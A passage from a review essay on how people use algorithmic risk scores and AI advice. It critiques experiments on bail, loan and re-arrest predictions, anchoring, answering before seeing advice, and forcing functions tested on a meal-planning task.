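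Green and Chen conclude that participants did not recognise the change. This is a reasonable reading, but each participant worked either with a score or without one, so nobody could compare their own decisions under both conditions. A judge whose court adopts a score partway through their career could in principle make that comparison.

### Did the deciders really perceive less risk?

The inference depends entirely on using the predictors' risk estimates to represent how deciders perceived risk. Predictors could earn up to $1 extra for accuracy, which gave them a reason to move their estimates towards the score, while deciders earned a flat $3. If the loan score affected deciders much less than predictors, deciders would have continued to see the risk as high, and the unchanged rejection rate would need no further explanation.

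Green and Chen reply that the score lowered perceived risk for 92.3% of loan applicants, but only 52.0% of those applicants had a lower rejection rate when participants saw the score. They argue that the objection holds only if the score lowered the predictors' estimates but raised the deciders' estimates for almost half of these people. This reply is weaker than it looks, because if the score had left the deciders' overall sense of risk unchanged, chance alone would have pushed about half of the rejection rates up and half down.

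The deciders evidently did use the score to tell applicants apart, however. Applicants whose perceived risk fell the most tended to fare better, with a difference of about 0.4 points in the rejection rate for each point of perceived risk. But the deciders did not act on the information that applicants in general were safer than people suppose.

One explanation is that people became more cautious, as Green and Chen infer. Another is that people without a score use a figure like 40% loosely, to mean an ordinary applicant. Seeing the score would then have given the predictors a more realistic scale, while the deciders, who never had to name a number, kept rejecting roughly the weakest fifth of applicants. In that case, nobody became more averse to risk. The borrowed estimates are consistent with both explanations, and under either one the better estimates led to no additional loans.

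Using the average risk estimate in place of each decider's own may also have exaggerated the bail result. Estimates for the same defendant varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of about 22 points, so the average is a poor guide to what any one decider thought. People who see the same score probably agree more, which would make the average a better guide. Regression slopes are usually steeper when the cause is measured more accurately, so some of the rise from 1.82 to 2.39 could reflect better measurement rather than a change in how people weigh risk.

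### Greater confidence as a rival cause

A score might also make people more confident in their risk estimates without making them care more about risk. A person who is unsure whether a defendant's risk is 20% may hesitate to act on that estimate, and a score that confirms it would remove the hesitation. People would then detain fewer defendants with low estimates and more with high ones, which matches the bail pattern.

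Green and Chen reject this explanation for three reasons. First, loan rejections rose at every level of perceived risk, but greater certainty that an applicant is safe should not make rejection more likely. Second, participants who saw a score did not report more confidence on a seven-point scale, whether they were predicting or deciding. Third, even if confidence were the cause, perceived risk would still have gained influence over who goes to jail.

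The loan pattern is evidence against confidence as the cause in that setting. It is weaker evidence about bail, where the effect took a different form for reasons that Green and Chen admit they do not know. The self-reports are relevant, but a single rating at the end of the task may miss how sure people felt about each estimate. The last reply is correct about the outcome, but anyone who wants to fix the problem needs to know the cause. If people relied more on the estimate only because it had become more reliable, that was sensible, and their steeper response to risk is not a distortion.

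Green and Chen consider two other explanations. Detention fell significantly, and changes in decisions followed changes in perceived risk, which would not have happened if the score had only added noise to decisions. They think it unlikely that the score made people think less of the benefits of a loan by enough to explain the results, and add that this too would be an unintended change in how people decide.

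### From online workers to officials

The results were stable among online workers. In a bail pilot in December 2019 and a repeat in May 2020, separate groups judged the same 100 defendants, and the two groups' detention rates for each defendant correlated at 0.97.

Green and Chen say their main limitation is that they tested laypeople. They cite research in which judges and financial professionals were subject to many of the same framing effects as other people, and financial professionals were sometimes more so. That makes a similar effect plausible among officials but doesn't establish one. A judge who has decided thousands of bail cases has settled habits and a statute to follow. Green and Chen suggest that the two settings may have differed because people already think about risk when they consider bail, but less so when they consider public loans. If existing habits matter that much,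 professionals could respond differently from laypeople. Green and Chen also knew of no government that used risk scores to allocate home-improvement loans, the subject of their loan task.

### Later evidence on weighting

In the two-stage model, decisions follow from perceived risk in a fairly regular way. But *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reports that in the re-arrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, no fixed rule linked participants' probability estimates to their yes-or-no answers. Participants with a score estimated probabilities better than people without one, but their yes-or-no answers were about as good as the others'. As in the loan result, better estimates did not lead to better choices. But here the yes-or-no question was itself a prediction, so competing values cannot explain why the answers did not improve.

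Tennis provides field evidence that professionals change how they decide, although the computer there checks calls rather than scoring risks. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) studied the introduction of Hawk-Eye, a camera system that shows where a ball landed when a player challenges a call. Officials make their first call without seeing the system's answer, so a change in those calls cannot come from new information about the ball. This avoids the difficulty that Green and Chen faced.

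Once challenges were allowed, officials called more close balls "in". The rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, while the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls landing up to 20 mm inside it. Almog and colleagues suggest that officials wanted to avoid having "out" calls overturned, which is more awkward because an "out" call stops play. The umpire must then decide whether to award or replay the point, and the players may dispute that ruling too. The tournaments did not adopt the system at random, and only 109 of the 698 matches were played before the change.

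*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) sets out a theory of how advice could have a similar effect on judges. Suppose a judge considers it equally bad to detain someone who would have behaved and to release someone who goes on to offend, and gives each mistake a weight of 1. The judge should detain anyone whose risk of offending is above 1 / (1 + 1) = 50%. Now suppose an algorithm recommends detention, and the judge expects to be blamed if a defendant released against this advice offends. If that blame adds a further 1 to the weight of the mistake, the cut-off falls to 1 / (1 + 1 + 1), or about 33%. The judge will now detain a defendant whose risk is 40%, even though that figure already takes full account of the algorithm's information.

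McLaughlin and Spiess extend the argument to scores without a recommendation, because people may read a high score as advice to be cautious. This fits the bail result, where high perceived risk led to more detention and low perceived risk to less. It fits the loan result poorly, because reading a low score as advice to approve should have made approval easier, but participants rejected even apparently safe applicants more often.

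Almog and colleagues cite Albright (2026), who found that lenient bail recommendations affected judges' decisions even though the information about risk stayed the same. This suggests that advice can shield judges from blame. Almog and colleagues also cite Grimon and Mills (2025) for the possibility that risk scores redirect people's attention without simply making them follow the scores.

Errors in the first stage can be serious on their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 radiologists computed probabilities of disease that were more accurate than the estimates of 78% of them. The radiologists' estimates moved towards these probabilities, but their average performance did not improve. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists giving the probabilities too little weight and treating them as independent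 of their own readings, although both came partly from the same X-ray. The paper's model assumes that each radiologist's cut-off for action is the same with or without the computed probabilities, so it rules out the kind of change that Green and Chen were looking for.

According to the review *Man and machine* (2026), risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions in real courts. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports what its researchers believe is the first randomised trial of such scores with working judges. But judges may weigh risk differently when they see a score, even if their decisions change little. In loan decisions, the rejection rate barely moved even though perceived risk fell by 14 points.

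## Predicting re-arrest before and after seeing the score

In Green and Chen's 2019 experiments, people predicted best when they made their own estimate before seeing the score. Anchoring is one reason to expect this, because people who have committed to an estimate should be harder to pull towards the score. But when Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2021, people who answered first ended up closer to the score than people who saw it from the start.

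### Forty offenders and two orders

The participants were 531 American workers on Mechanical Turk. Each read short profiles of 40 offenders from the Pennsylvania sentencing records. For each offender, they estimated the likelihood of re-arrest within three years on a slider from 0% to 100%, then gave a yes-or-no prediction. The instructions gave the re-arrest rate among all the offenders, 42%, and explained what it means for a score to be calibrated.

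In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted re-arrest for the first 14 offenders without a score and learned the true outcome after each answer. For the next 25, they had the score but did not learn the outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 260 people to see the score together with the profile and 271 to answer first, then see the score and revise. The revision screen showed their earlier answers next to the score. For the last offender, everyone saw the score with the profile from the start, and the two groups' answers hardly differed.

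Participants saw the score only as a percentage. With a cut-off of 50%, its predictions were correct about 66% of the time. Participants earned $1.50 plus up to $5 for accuracy on the 25 offenders with scores. About half of that bonus depended on the Brier score of their percentage estimates, and the rest on their yes-or-no answers.

### Percentages and yes-or-no answers

Participants estimated the risk of re-arrest at 50.4% on average, while the average score and the actual re-arrest rate were both 42%. They were further off in their yes-or-no answers, predicting re-arrest for 59.2% of the offenders, twice the 29.5% who scored above the cut-off.

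Under the payment rules, it made sense to answer "yes" only when the risk seemed to be above 50%. Someone who put the risk at 40% could expect to earn 12 cents by answering "no" and 8 cents by answering "yes". Yet participants answered "yes" for 44% of the offenders whose risk they put between 40% and 49%, and for 76% of those they put at exactly 50%. Only about a third of participants always followed the 50% rule.

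The experiment by Fogliato and colleagues showed that researchers cannot safely infer people's yes-or-no answers from their percentages, a method some earlier studies used. Applying a 50% cut-off to the percentages gives a false-alarm rate of 40.8%, but the rate in participants' actual answers was 49.2%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that some participants struggled with probabilities, answered carelessly or thought missing a re-arrest was worse than wrongly predicting one. They also consider confusion about the slider, but think it unlikely. The experiment could not separate these causes.

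The score also changed people's percentage estimates more than their yes-or-no answers. In the answer-first group, estimates were an average of 18.8 percentage points from the score before people saw it and 13.3 points from it afterwards, with an average weight of advice of 0.37. People changed only 10.2% of their yes-or-no answers, and almost a third of those changes went against the score. Agreement between their yes-or-no answers and the score rose from 61.7% to 65.4%.

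This small rise probably understates how far people accepted the score, because they never saw it expressed as a yes or no. A participant who saw 42% and answered "yes" may not have felt any disagreement with the score. People switched about half the time when their first answer was "no" and the score was above 50%, but only 14.8% of the time when their first answer was "yes" and the score was below 50%. Low personal cut-offs would explain this difference too, since someone who thinks a 35% risk justifies a "yes" has no reason to change that answer on seeing a score of 40%.

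The revisions barely improved accuracy. The share of correct yes-or-no answers rose from 56.7% to 57.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Answering "no" every time would have been right for about 58% of offenders.

### Closer to the score after answering first

The table compares the two groups on the 25 offenders with scores.

| | Saw the score at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the score, first estimate | – | 18.8 points |
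| Average distance from the score, final estimate | 16.1 points | 13.3 points |
| Final yes-or-no answers that disagreed with the score | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Final yes-or-no answers that were correct | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Percentages that participants said they had revised because of the score | 35.7% | 58.9% |

If the first estimates reasonably reflect what people think unaided, seeing the score from the start brought people's estimates 2.7 points closer to it, and seeing it after making a first estimate brought them 5.5 points closer. A pilot study with 50 participants gave a similar result. Final estimates were about 12 points from the score for those who saw it from the start and about 9 points for those who answered first.

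This result weakens the case for the answer-first design as protection against a bad score, because writing down an estimate did not make people keep to it. Moving closer to a score can improve predictions when the score is accurate. This one was more accurate than most participants, and Green and Chen's answer-first group may have done well partly by using a good score more. But a court that adopted the design to keep its judges independent could find that they follow the score more closely.

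Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations. People who saw the score at once may have wanted to show that they were doing the work rather than copying, whereas people who answered first had already shown this. Or those who answered first may have noticed that the score was often near their own estimate and trusted it more. This second explanation has less support, since 79.3% of those who answered first said they trusted the tool, compared with 76.5% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

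A follow-up, *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022), also counts against it. The study used the same Pennsylvania records and had all 493 participants make their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. On ten hard cases, the researchers switched between two models of similar accuracy so that the prediction shown matched the participant's nine times, five times or once. In later cases, participants who had seen nine matches followed the algorithm little more than those who had seen one.

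The request to revise may itself have influenced people's predictions. Someone who sees their earlier answer beside a different number, and then has to answer again, may take this as a hint to change it. People who saw the score from the start answered only once, so they got no such hint. To measure this effect, the researchers would have needed another group that saw the score from the start and then answered a second time.

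Other research supports this result. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared the two orders in five studies and found each time that people who saw the advice first adjusted away from it, so fewer of their estimates ended up close to it. In one of the studies, people's confidence in the advice helped to explain the effect. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, which summarises this research, people who answered first were more accurate and less influenced by bad advice. Both orders were better than having no advice. Fogliato and colleagues' results were less favourable to the answer-first design.

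### Ten seconds per case

Participants took a median of 10 seconds and an average of 15 to read a profile, set the slider and answer yes or no. Revised answers took 9.4 seconds on average. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that participants in earlier studies of re-arrest may have spent less than 15 seconds on each defendant.

Participants worked faster than their total survey times suggest. They took 28 minutes on average to finish, but spent only about 11 to 15 of those minutes on the 40 assessments. A typical participant apparently took breaks, because assessing a single offender often took up a large share of the time.

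The result on answering first may depend on how long people spent on their answers. An answer given in ten seconds may be little more than a guess, and people give up guesses easily. A judge who has heard both sides might defend a first estimate more firmly. However, Fogliato and colleagues repeated the comparison excluding answers that took under 3, 5 or 10 seconds and still found no anchoring. Time spent was also only weakly related to accuracy, and most of that relation came from people who rushed through the whole survey and did badly.

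Of the 1,438 people who tried the survey, about 900 failed an attention check, a profile that stated the correct yes-or-no answer in its text. Excluding them removed people who weren't reading, so the results come only from the more attentive workers. Most of the checks came in the part of the survey where the two groups had different tasks, so the comparison between the groups is strictly random only if similar people failed in both. The 2022 follow-up lost 369 of its 862 recruits to failed attention checks.

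A display glitch affected another 188 of the 531 participants. They first saw all the offenders for whom the score was right, then all those for whom it was wrong. The glitch didn't change the scores, and it affected both groups about equally. Fogliato and colleagues found that it made no clear difference to trust or reliance. That is plausible, because participants didn't learn the outcomes in this part of the survey and so couldn't have seen the score becoming less accurate.

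Participants learned the outcomes of the first 14 cases, and the survey marked each of their answers in green or red. Their guesses about how many they had got right correlated with the true number at 0.49, though this may only reflect counting the marks. In the next 25 cases, where they didn't learn the outcomes, the correlation disappeared. On average, they thought they had been right 65.7% of the time, when the true figure was 57.5%.

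### The dispute over anchoring

Vaccaro and Waldo (2019), in *The effects of mixing machine learning and human judgement*, concluded that risk scores act as anchors. They used profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American state courts use to predict re-offending.

Their first experiment compared three groups of 75 Mechanical Turk workers. Those who saw only the profiles made correct yes-or-no predictions 54.2% of the time. Those who also saw the COMPAS score were right 51.0% of the time, and those who saw the score with a warning about possible bias against minorities were right 53.5% of the time. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time.

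In the second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo showed one group each defendant's COMPAS score lowered by three points and showed the other group the score raised by three, keeping all scores between 0 and 10. Participants then gave the defendant their own score, which averaged 3.88 in the group that saw lowered scores and 5.96 in the group that saw raised ones. On Vaccaro and Waldo's measure, about 57% of the gap between the displayed scores carried over into participants' own scores.

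The two teams used "anchoring" for different comparisons. Everybody in Vaccaro and Waldo's second experiment saw a score together with the profile, so the result shows that a higher score leads to higher estimates. Fogliato and colleagues asked whether a score has more influence when people see it first. Both findings can be true, and the answer-first group's weight of advice of 0.37 shows that the Pennsylvania score influenced people as well. Rosbach and colleagues measure anchoring by the weight of advice itself, so their pathologists' average of 0.51 counts as a moderate anchoring effect.

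Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to using that term for people who move their estimates towards a risk score. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration of anchoring, people saw a wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The average guesses were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, though the wheel had nothing to do with the question. A risk score, unlike the wheel, carries information, so a sensible person who knows little about re-offending should move towards it. Collins adds that in most statistical tasks people with a machine's help do worse than the machine alone, which suggests that they usually move too little.

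His argument applies to Vaccaro and Waldo's participants, who had no way of knowing that the scores were false. But their result matters whatever one calls it, because if a clerical error had raised a defendant's score by three points, much of that error would have carried over into the participants' predictions. Vaccaro and Waldo also cite an experiment in which judges rolled loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Judges who rolled a high number gave an average sentence of eight months, compared with five months for those who rolled a low number. The dice gave no information about the case, so professional experience evidently doesn't stop irrelevant numbers from influencing judgement.

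### Format, feedback and pay

The studies also differed in format, which could change how much people used the score. Vaccaro and Waldo showed participants a number on a short scale with a risk-level label and asked for a score of their own, so copying or slightly adjusting the number was easy. Fogliato and colleagues showed a percentage and asked for a percentage in return. Their scale was finer, but copying should not have been much harder. Participants saw no yes-or-no prediction they could copy, which helps explain why so few yes-or-no answers changed.

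Feedback is another possible explanation. Participants in Fogliato and colleagues' study had practised on 14 cases with known outcomes, which may have given them a view of their own to defend. Vaccaro and Waldo describe no such practice. But both of Fogliato and colleagues' groups had the same practice, so practice alone cannot explain why the answer-first group moved closer to the score.

Pay seems less likely to matter. Vaccaro and Waldo paid a bonus only to people whose overall accuracy exceeded 65%, while Fogliato and colleagues rewarded every answer. For some participants, the 2022 follow-up paid twice as much for correct predictions of one outcome (re-arrest or no re-arrest) as for the other, and found no evidence that this changed predictions or reliance. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) found that laypeople were more responsive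 to a machine's advice when paid to follow it, but not when paid for accuracy.

### Newer experiments on the order of advice

Later experiments with laypeople more strongly support answering before seeing the advice, at least when the advice is plainly wrong. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, modelled their task on RisCanvi, a tool that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will re-offend. Officials there see its assessment first and then confirm or change it. They change it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it classes as high risk re-offend.

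Across two experiments, Agudo and colleagues found that a wrong assessment from a supposed AI system made people's judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging. In the first experiment, 150 people in an online Spanish sample judged the guilt of three defendants from witness statements. The system agreed with the statements in the first two cases and wrongly contradicted them in the third.

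Part of this difference comes from the design, because people who judged first recorded their judgement before the wrong assessment appeared. The experiment therefore shows the harm done by early bad advice more clearly than it shows how people revise their judgements. The task also differed from predicting re-arrest, because a careful reader could use seven statements pointing towards guilt or innocence to tell that the system was wrong. An offender's age and record do not let a reader check a score of 40% in this way.

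Varying the order of advice and answer from case to case may be worse than either fixed order. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that, with or without time pressure, participants overrelied more when the advice came sometimes before and sometimes after their answer than when it always came after. The studies reviewed in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) give mixed results on the benefits of answering first. It has reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people who see the advice first are faster and more confident, and one study found no difference in accuracy between the two orders.

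### No racial difference in the use of the score

Green and Chen had found that people were more willing to raise their risk estimates in response to the score when the defendant was Black. Fogliato and colleagues tested for this difference by comparing each answer-first participant's estimates before and after seeing the score, and by comparing average estimates for the same offender with and without it. On both measures, the score influenced estimates about equally for Black and white offenders.

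This failure to replicate weakens the earlier finding but does not refute it. Fogliato and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001, a much stricter standard than the usual 0.05, so they could have missed a small effect. Unlike Green and Chen's model, theirs also used the offender's race, because the models they tried without it overestimated the risk for white offenders relative to Black offenders.

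Although the score influenced predictions equally for Black and white offenders, error rates differed. Among offenders whom police did not re-arrest, participants who saw the score wrongly predicted re-arrest for 60.7% of Black offenders and 46.5% of white offenders. There would be some gap even if people used the score in the same way for everyone, because the recorded re-arrest rate was 51% for Black offenders and 37.1% for white offenders.

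### What judges weigh besides risk

Fogliato and colleagues also had the sentences these offenders actually received, so they could compare participants' predictions with judges' decisions to incarcerate. Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines rely mainly on two scores, one for the gravity of the offence and one for the offender's prior record. The researchers fitted the same equation to the judges' decisions and the participants' predictions to see how each changed with these two scores.

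A worse prior record had a similar effect on judges' incarceration decisions and participants' re-arrest predictions. Each additional level multiplied the odds of incarceration by about 1.46 and the odds of a re-arrest prediction by about 1.43. The gravity of the offence affected judges' decisions far more than participants' predictions. Each additional level multiplied the odds of incarceration by 1.63 and the odds of a re-arrest prediction by 1.05.

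In drug cases, judges incarcerated 68% of people charged with felonies and 21% of those charged with misdemeanours, which are less serious. The re-arrest rates were almost the same, 47% and 45%. Someone predicting re-arrest should therefore treat the two groups much alike, but a judge who believes that punishment should fit the crime will incarcerate more of the people charged with felonies.

Even a perfect experiment on prediction could not show how a score would change a court's sentences. Fogliato and colleagues would not be surprised if judges predicted re-arrest much as their participants did. But a judge might accept a lower estimate of risk and still impose the same sentence because the crime was serious.

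Scores can also enter the process at points that the experiments don't imitate. In Pennsylvania, the sentencing tool helps determine when the court orders a fuller report on the offender. In New Jersey, the pretrial score also informs the choice between a summons and an arrest warrant. Experiments in which participants type a percentage after reading one profile include neither decision, so they can miss effects that build up over several decisions.

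## Three forcing functions tested on a meal-planning task

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) adapted forcing functions from medicine to AI advice and tested three designs on online workers choosing healthier ingredients for a meal. Taken together, the designs helped people catch wrong advice but did not raise overall accuracy.

### Fast thinking, slow thinking and misdiagnosis

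The case for forcing functions rests on dual-process theory, which holds that people make decisions in two ways. Kahneman made popular the labels System 1, for fast, automatic thinking that works by rules of thumb, and System 2, for slow, deliberate thinking. People use System 2 sparingly because it takes effort. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies, in which Louise David and colleagues found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

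Fast thinking often works well. A doctor who recognises a common disease at a glance is using pattern matching that took years to acquire. But rules of thumb also lead to predictable errors, even among experts. Research on misdiagnosis suggests that the doctor very often had the necessary knowledge but put the information together incorrectly.

In medicine, a forcing function acts while the doctor is making a diagnosis. It may be a checklist, a "time-out" in which the doctor stops to reconsider, or a rule that the doctor must explicitly exclude an alternative. According to Buçinca and colleagues, studies indicate that such steps improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias, which depends on their remembering the lesson when they see patients.

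They argue that AI advice creates a similar problem, because people may follow their general impression of the system's competence without judging each explanation. If that is right, better explanations will do little good until something makes people read them.

### Finding the ingredient to remove

Buçinca and colleagues chose nutrition because judges and doctors are difficult and expensive to recruit, while most people know something about food. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. They picked the ingredient to remove, then its replacement, each from its own list of about ten. Random guessing would get the first step right about 10% of the time and both steps right about 1% of the time.

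A formula determined the best replacement. The researchers measured the flavour similarity of two ingredients as the number of flavour molecules they share divided by the number found in either. They then combined the similarity, *s*, with the proportional cut in carbohydrates, *c*, using the harmonic mean:

rank score = 2*sc* / (*s* + *c*)

This average is high only if both numbers are high. A replacement with *s* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.9 scores 0.18, while one with 0.5 on both scores 0.5, although both have an ordinary average of 0.5. Only the top-ranked replacement counted as fully correct.

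The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control its mistakes. It gave correct advice for 75% of the meals. For the other 25%, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing the second highest, which contained little carbohydrate. The advice listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so people could see what had gone wrong by comparing the list with the meal, for example if the plate held rice but the list didn't mention it.

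| Design | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | The photograph and the two lists of choices |
| Explanation | Also the recognised ingredients and four suggested replacements, with the carbohydrate cut and flavour similarity of each |
| Explanation with uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's percentage confidence when it was unsure |
| On request | The advice and explanation only after pressing a button |
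| Answer-first | The advice and explanation after a first answer, with a chance to revise |
| Wait | The advice and explanation after 30 seconds of a message that the AI was processing the image |

The last three designs are the forcing functions. The wait was meant to give people time to form their own idea of the answer, which they could then compare with the explanation.

The analysis covers 199 American workers on Mechanical Turk. The researchers recruited 260, but excluded 49 who kept removing ingredients that weren't on the plate and 12 who saw only designs that the paper doesn't report. Each participant worked through 13 meals with one design and 13 with another, and the first meal in each set was practice. Everyone earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes, and the best performer in each of three batches got another $3, so for most participants pay didn't depend on getting meals right.

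### Catching the AI's mistakes

The table pools the two plain explanation designs and the three forcing functions, as the main analysis did.

| | No AI | Plain explanation | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both steps right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI on both steps | – | 30% | 26% |
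| **Over all meals** | | | |
| Removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Got both steps right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When participants chose what to remove, forcing functions reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. The share who made some other mistake hardly changed, at 27% with plain explanations and 26% with forcing functions. Participants who stopped following the wrong advice therefore mostly found the right answer.

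But people who never saw the AI got 49% of these same meals right. Wrong advice with a plain explanation lowered that figure by 41 percentage points. Forcing functions recovered only 19 of those points, so participants given wrong advice still did much worse than those given none.

For the complete answer, the fall in overreliance from 30% to 26% could be due to chance, so the paper's claim that forcing functions significantly reduced overreliance is true only of the first step. However, that step is the better test of whether people noticed the mistake. The two-step measure does not count a participant as overreliant if they accepted the AI's wrong ingredient but chose their own replacement, even though the rice is still in the meal. The average cut in carbohydrates also suggests that forcing functions helped. When the AI was wrong, people cut carbohydrates by 24% without AI, 3% with a plain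 explanation and 11% with a forcing function.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing functions, but the experiment was too small to rank them. Judging by the number of wrong suggestions analysed, about 44 people used each design that included advice, and each person saw three wrong suggestions with it. The result therefore doesn't help a court or hospital choose between a compulsory wait and an answer-first screen.

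### Why total accuracy stayed the same

Forcing functions helped when the AI was wrong, but they did not significantly change overall accuracy. People got the first step right 57% of the time with them and 56% without, and both steps right 33% of the time with them and 35% without. This is probably because people also relied less on the AI's advice when it was right.

The published averages allow an estimate of how much forcing functions lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The AI was right three-quarters of the time, so overall accuracy is 0.75 × accuracy with right advice + 0.25 × accuracy with wrong advice. On the first step, accuracy with right advice was therefore about (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 72% for plain explanations and (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 67% for forcing functions. Compared with plain explanations, forcing functions raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter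 of meals with wrong advice and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest. Weighted by share of meals, that is a gain of 4.75 points and a loss of 3.75, so overall accuracy rose by one point.

Whether forcing functions raise total accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the same gain and loss applied to an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing functions would lower total accuracy by 2.6 points (0.1 × 19 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.6). With an AI that was right 60% of the time, they would raise it by 4.6 points. They would break even at an AI accuracy of about 79%. This threshold is rough, because the figures come from rounded averages and people might treat a better or worse AI differently. Still, forcing functions help most when the AI's advice is poor, and an agency would presumably do better to replace such an AI.

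Total accuracy also counts all errors equally, however serious they are. A hospital might accept a few more small errors if doctors caught more of the dangerous ones, so it could want a forcing function even with a very accurate system. In the meal task, neither kind of error did any harm.

No group matched the AI, which would have scored 75% on its own.

### People did worst with designs they liked

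After each set of meals, participants rated the system on five-point scales. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to least like the designs that protected them best. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted a system more, or were keener to use it again, did get fewer answers right. Those who found the task harder were better at spotting the right ingredient to remove.

The averages for the designs give much weaker support. Participants rated forcing functions as more complex than plain explanations (2.95 against 2.64). Trust was lower with forcing functions (3.72 against 3.91), as was willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but both differences could be due to chance. Ratings of difficulty were almost identical. Participants liked working without the AI least and found it hardest.

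So the trade-off appears mainly in correlations, which can arise even if the design has no effect. Someone who trusts an AI will follow it more often, and so make more mistakes when it is wrong, whichever design they use. Participants who liked a system more were also worse at finding the right ingredient when the AI was right, which overreliance can't explain. These participants may have paid less attention or known less about food.

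Even if this objection is right, an agency that picks a tool by asking its staff which version they prefer has no reason to expect them to choose the one that helps them catch errors.

### Who benefits

Need for cognition is a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants at the median. They worried that a remedy that demands effort might mostly help people who like effort and were already doing better. The high group did do better on this task, getting both steps right 44% of the time, compared with 23% for the low group.

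| When the AI was wrong | High group: plain explanation | High group: forcing function | Low group: plain explanation | Low group: forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI suggested | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Got both steps right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

The paper concludes that forcing functions benefited the high group more. This is clearest for the full answer, where the high group gained 9 points, a significant improvement, and the low group gained 3, which was not significant. In finding the ingredient to remove, both groups improved significantly, the high group by 21 points and the low group by 17.

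A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. The researchers report no test of the difference between the two gains. Based on the published standard errors, the 6-point difference for the full answer has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance could easily have produced it, and the evidence that the groups differ is suggestive at best.

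With plain explanations, the high group, though more thoughtful, also followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient more often than the low group, 77% of the time against 50%. The low group didn't benefit from following the AI less, because it made more errors of its own, 38% against 16%. Even with a forcing function, the high group followed wrong advice more often than the low group did without one.

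High scorers, who seemed to benefit more from the forcing functions, trusted them less than plain explanations and were less willing to use them. Low scorers' ratings hardly differed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people low in need for cognition might therefore accept stricter interventions and benefit more from them, but the study did not show that they would benefit more.

### What a photograph of a meal can tell a court

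Buçinca and colleagues name the single, low-stakes task as a key limitation. They have "some confidence" that the results will generalise, because even experts making critical decisions use mental shortcuts. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, told Communications of the ACM that professionals may accept friction in healthcare or legal judgements, whereas consumers typically abandon systems that demand effort. The meal experiment can't test his opinion.

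The kind of error matters more for risk scores than the stakes do. A participant who stopped to look at the photograph could see that the AI had missed the rice, and could base a first answer on what they saw and defend it. A judge cannot check a risk of re-arrest this way. This may be why answering first helped to protect people in the meal-planning task, while people who answered first in Fogliato and colleagues' re-arrest experiment ended up closer to the score.

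A forcing function could still help a judge catch obvious errors in the file, but there is much less reason to expect it to improve the judge's estimate of risk.

It is also unclear whether the designs worked by making people think, because the experiment recorded answers and ratings but not reasoning. Overreliance could have fallen without anyone reading the explanations more closely, if some people never pressed the button in the on-request design or ignored the advice in the answer-first design and kept their own answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing functions may instead change behaviour by making the task harder, which fits their view that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits.

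Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, doubts that researchers can learn much from such results. She writes on a statistics blog that she is disappointed when researchers find that interrupting people improves their decisions. If a pause is enough, researchers were wrong to assume that people were already deciding deliberately. She thinks the harder cases are those in which people reason carefully from mistaken beliefs, which a pause won't correct.

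Her objection is fairly strong for risk scores. A judge who reads "level five" as an 80% risk could think about it for an hour and still be wrong. But Hullman also gives a reason to run these experiments. If much of an improvement comes from interrupting people, it is better to know that than to credit a new explanation. An unsigned comment under her post proposes using a forcing function as a baseline for what attention alone can achieve, so that a new kind of explanation would have to work better than a simple pause.

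### Partial explanations

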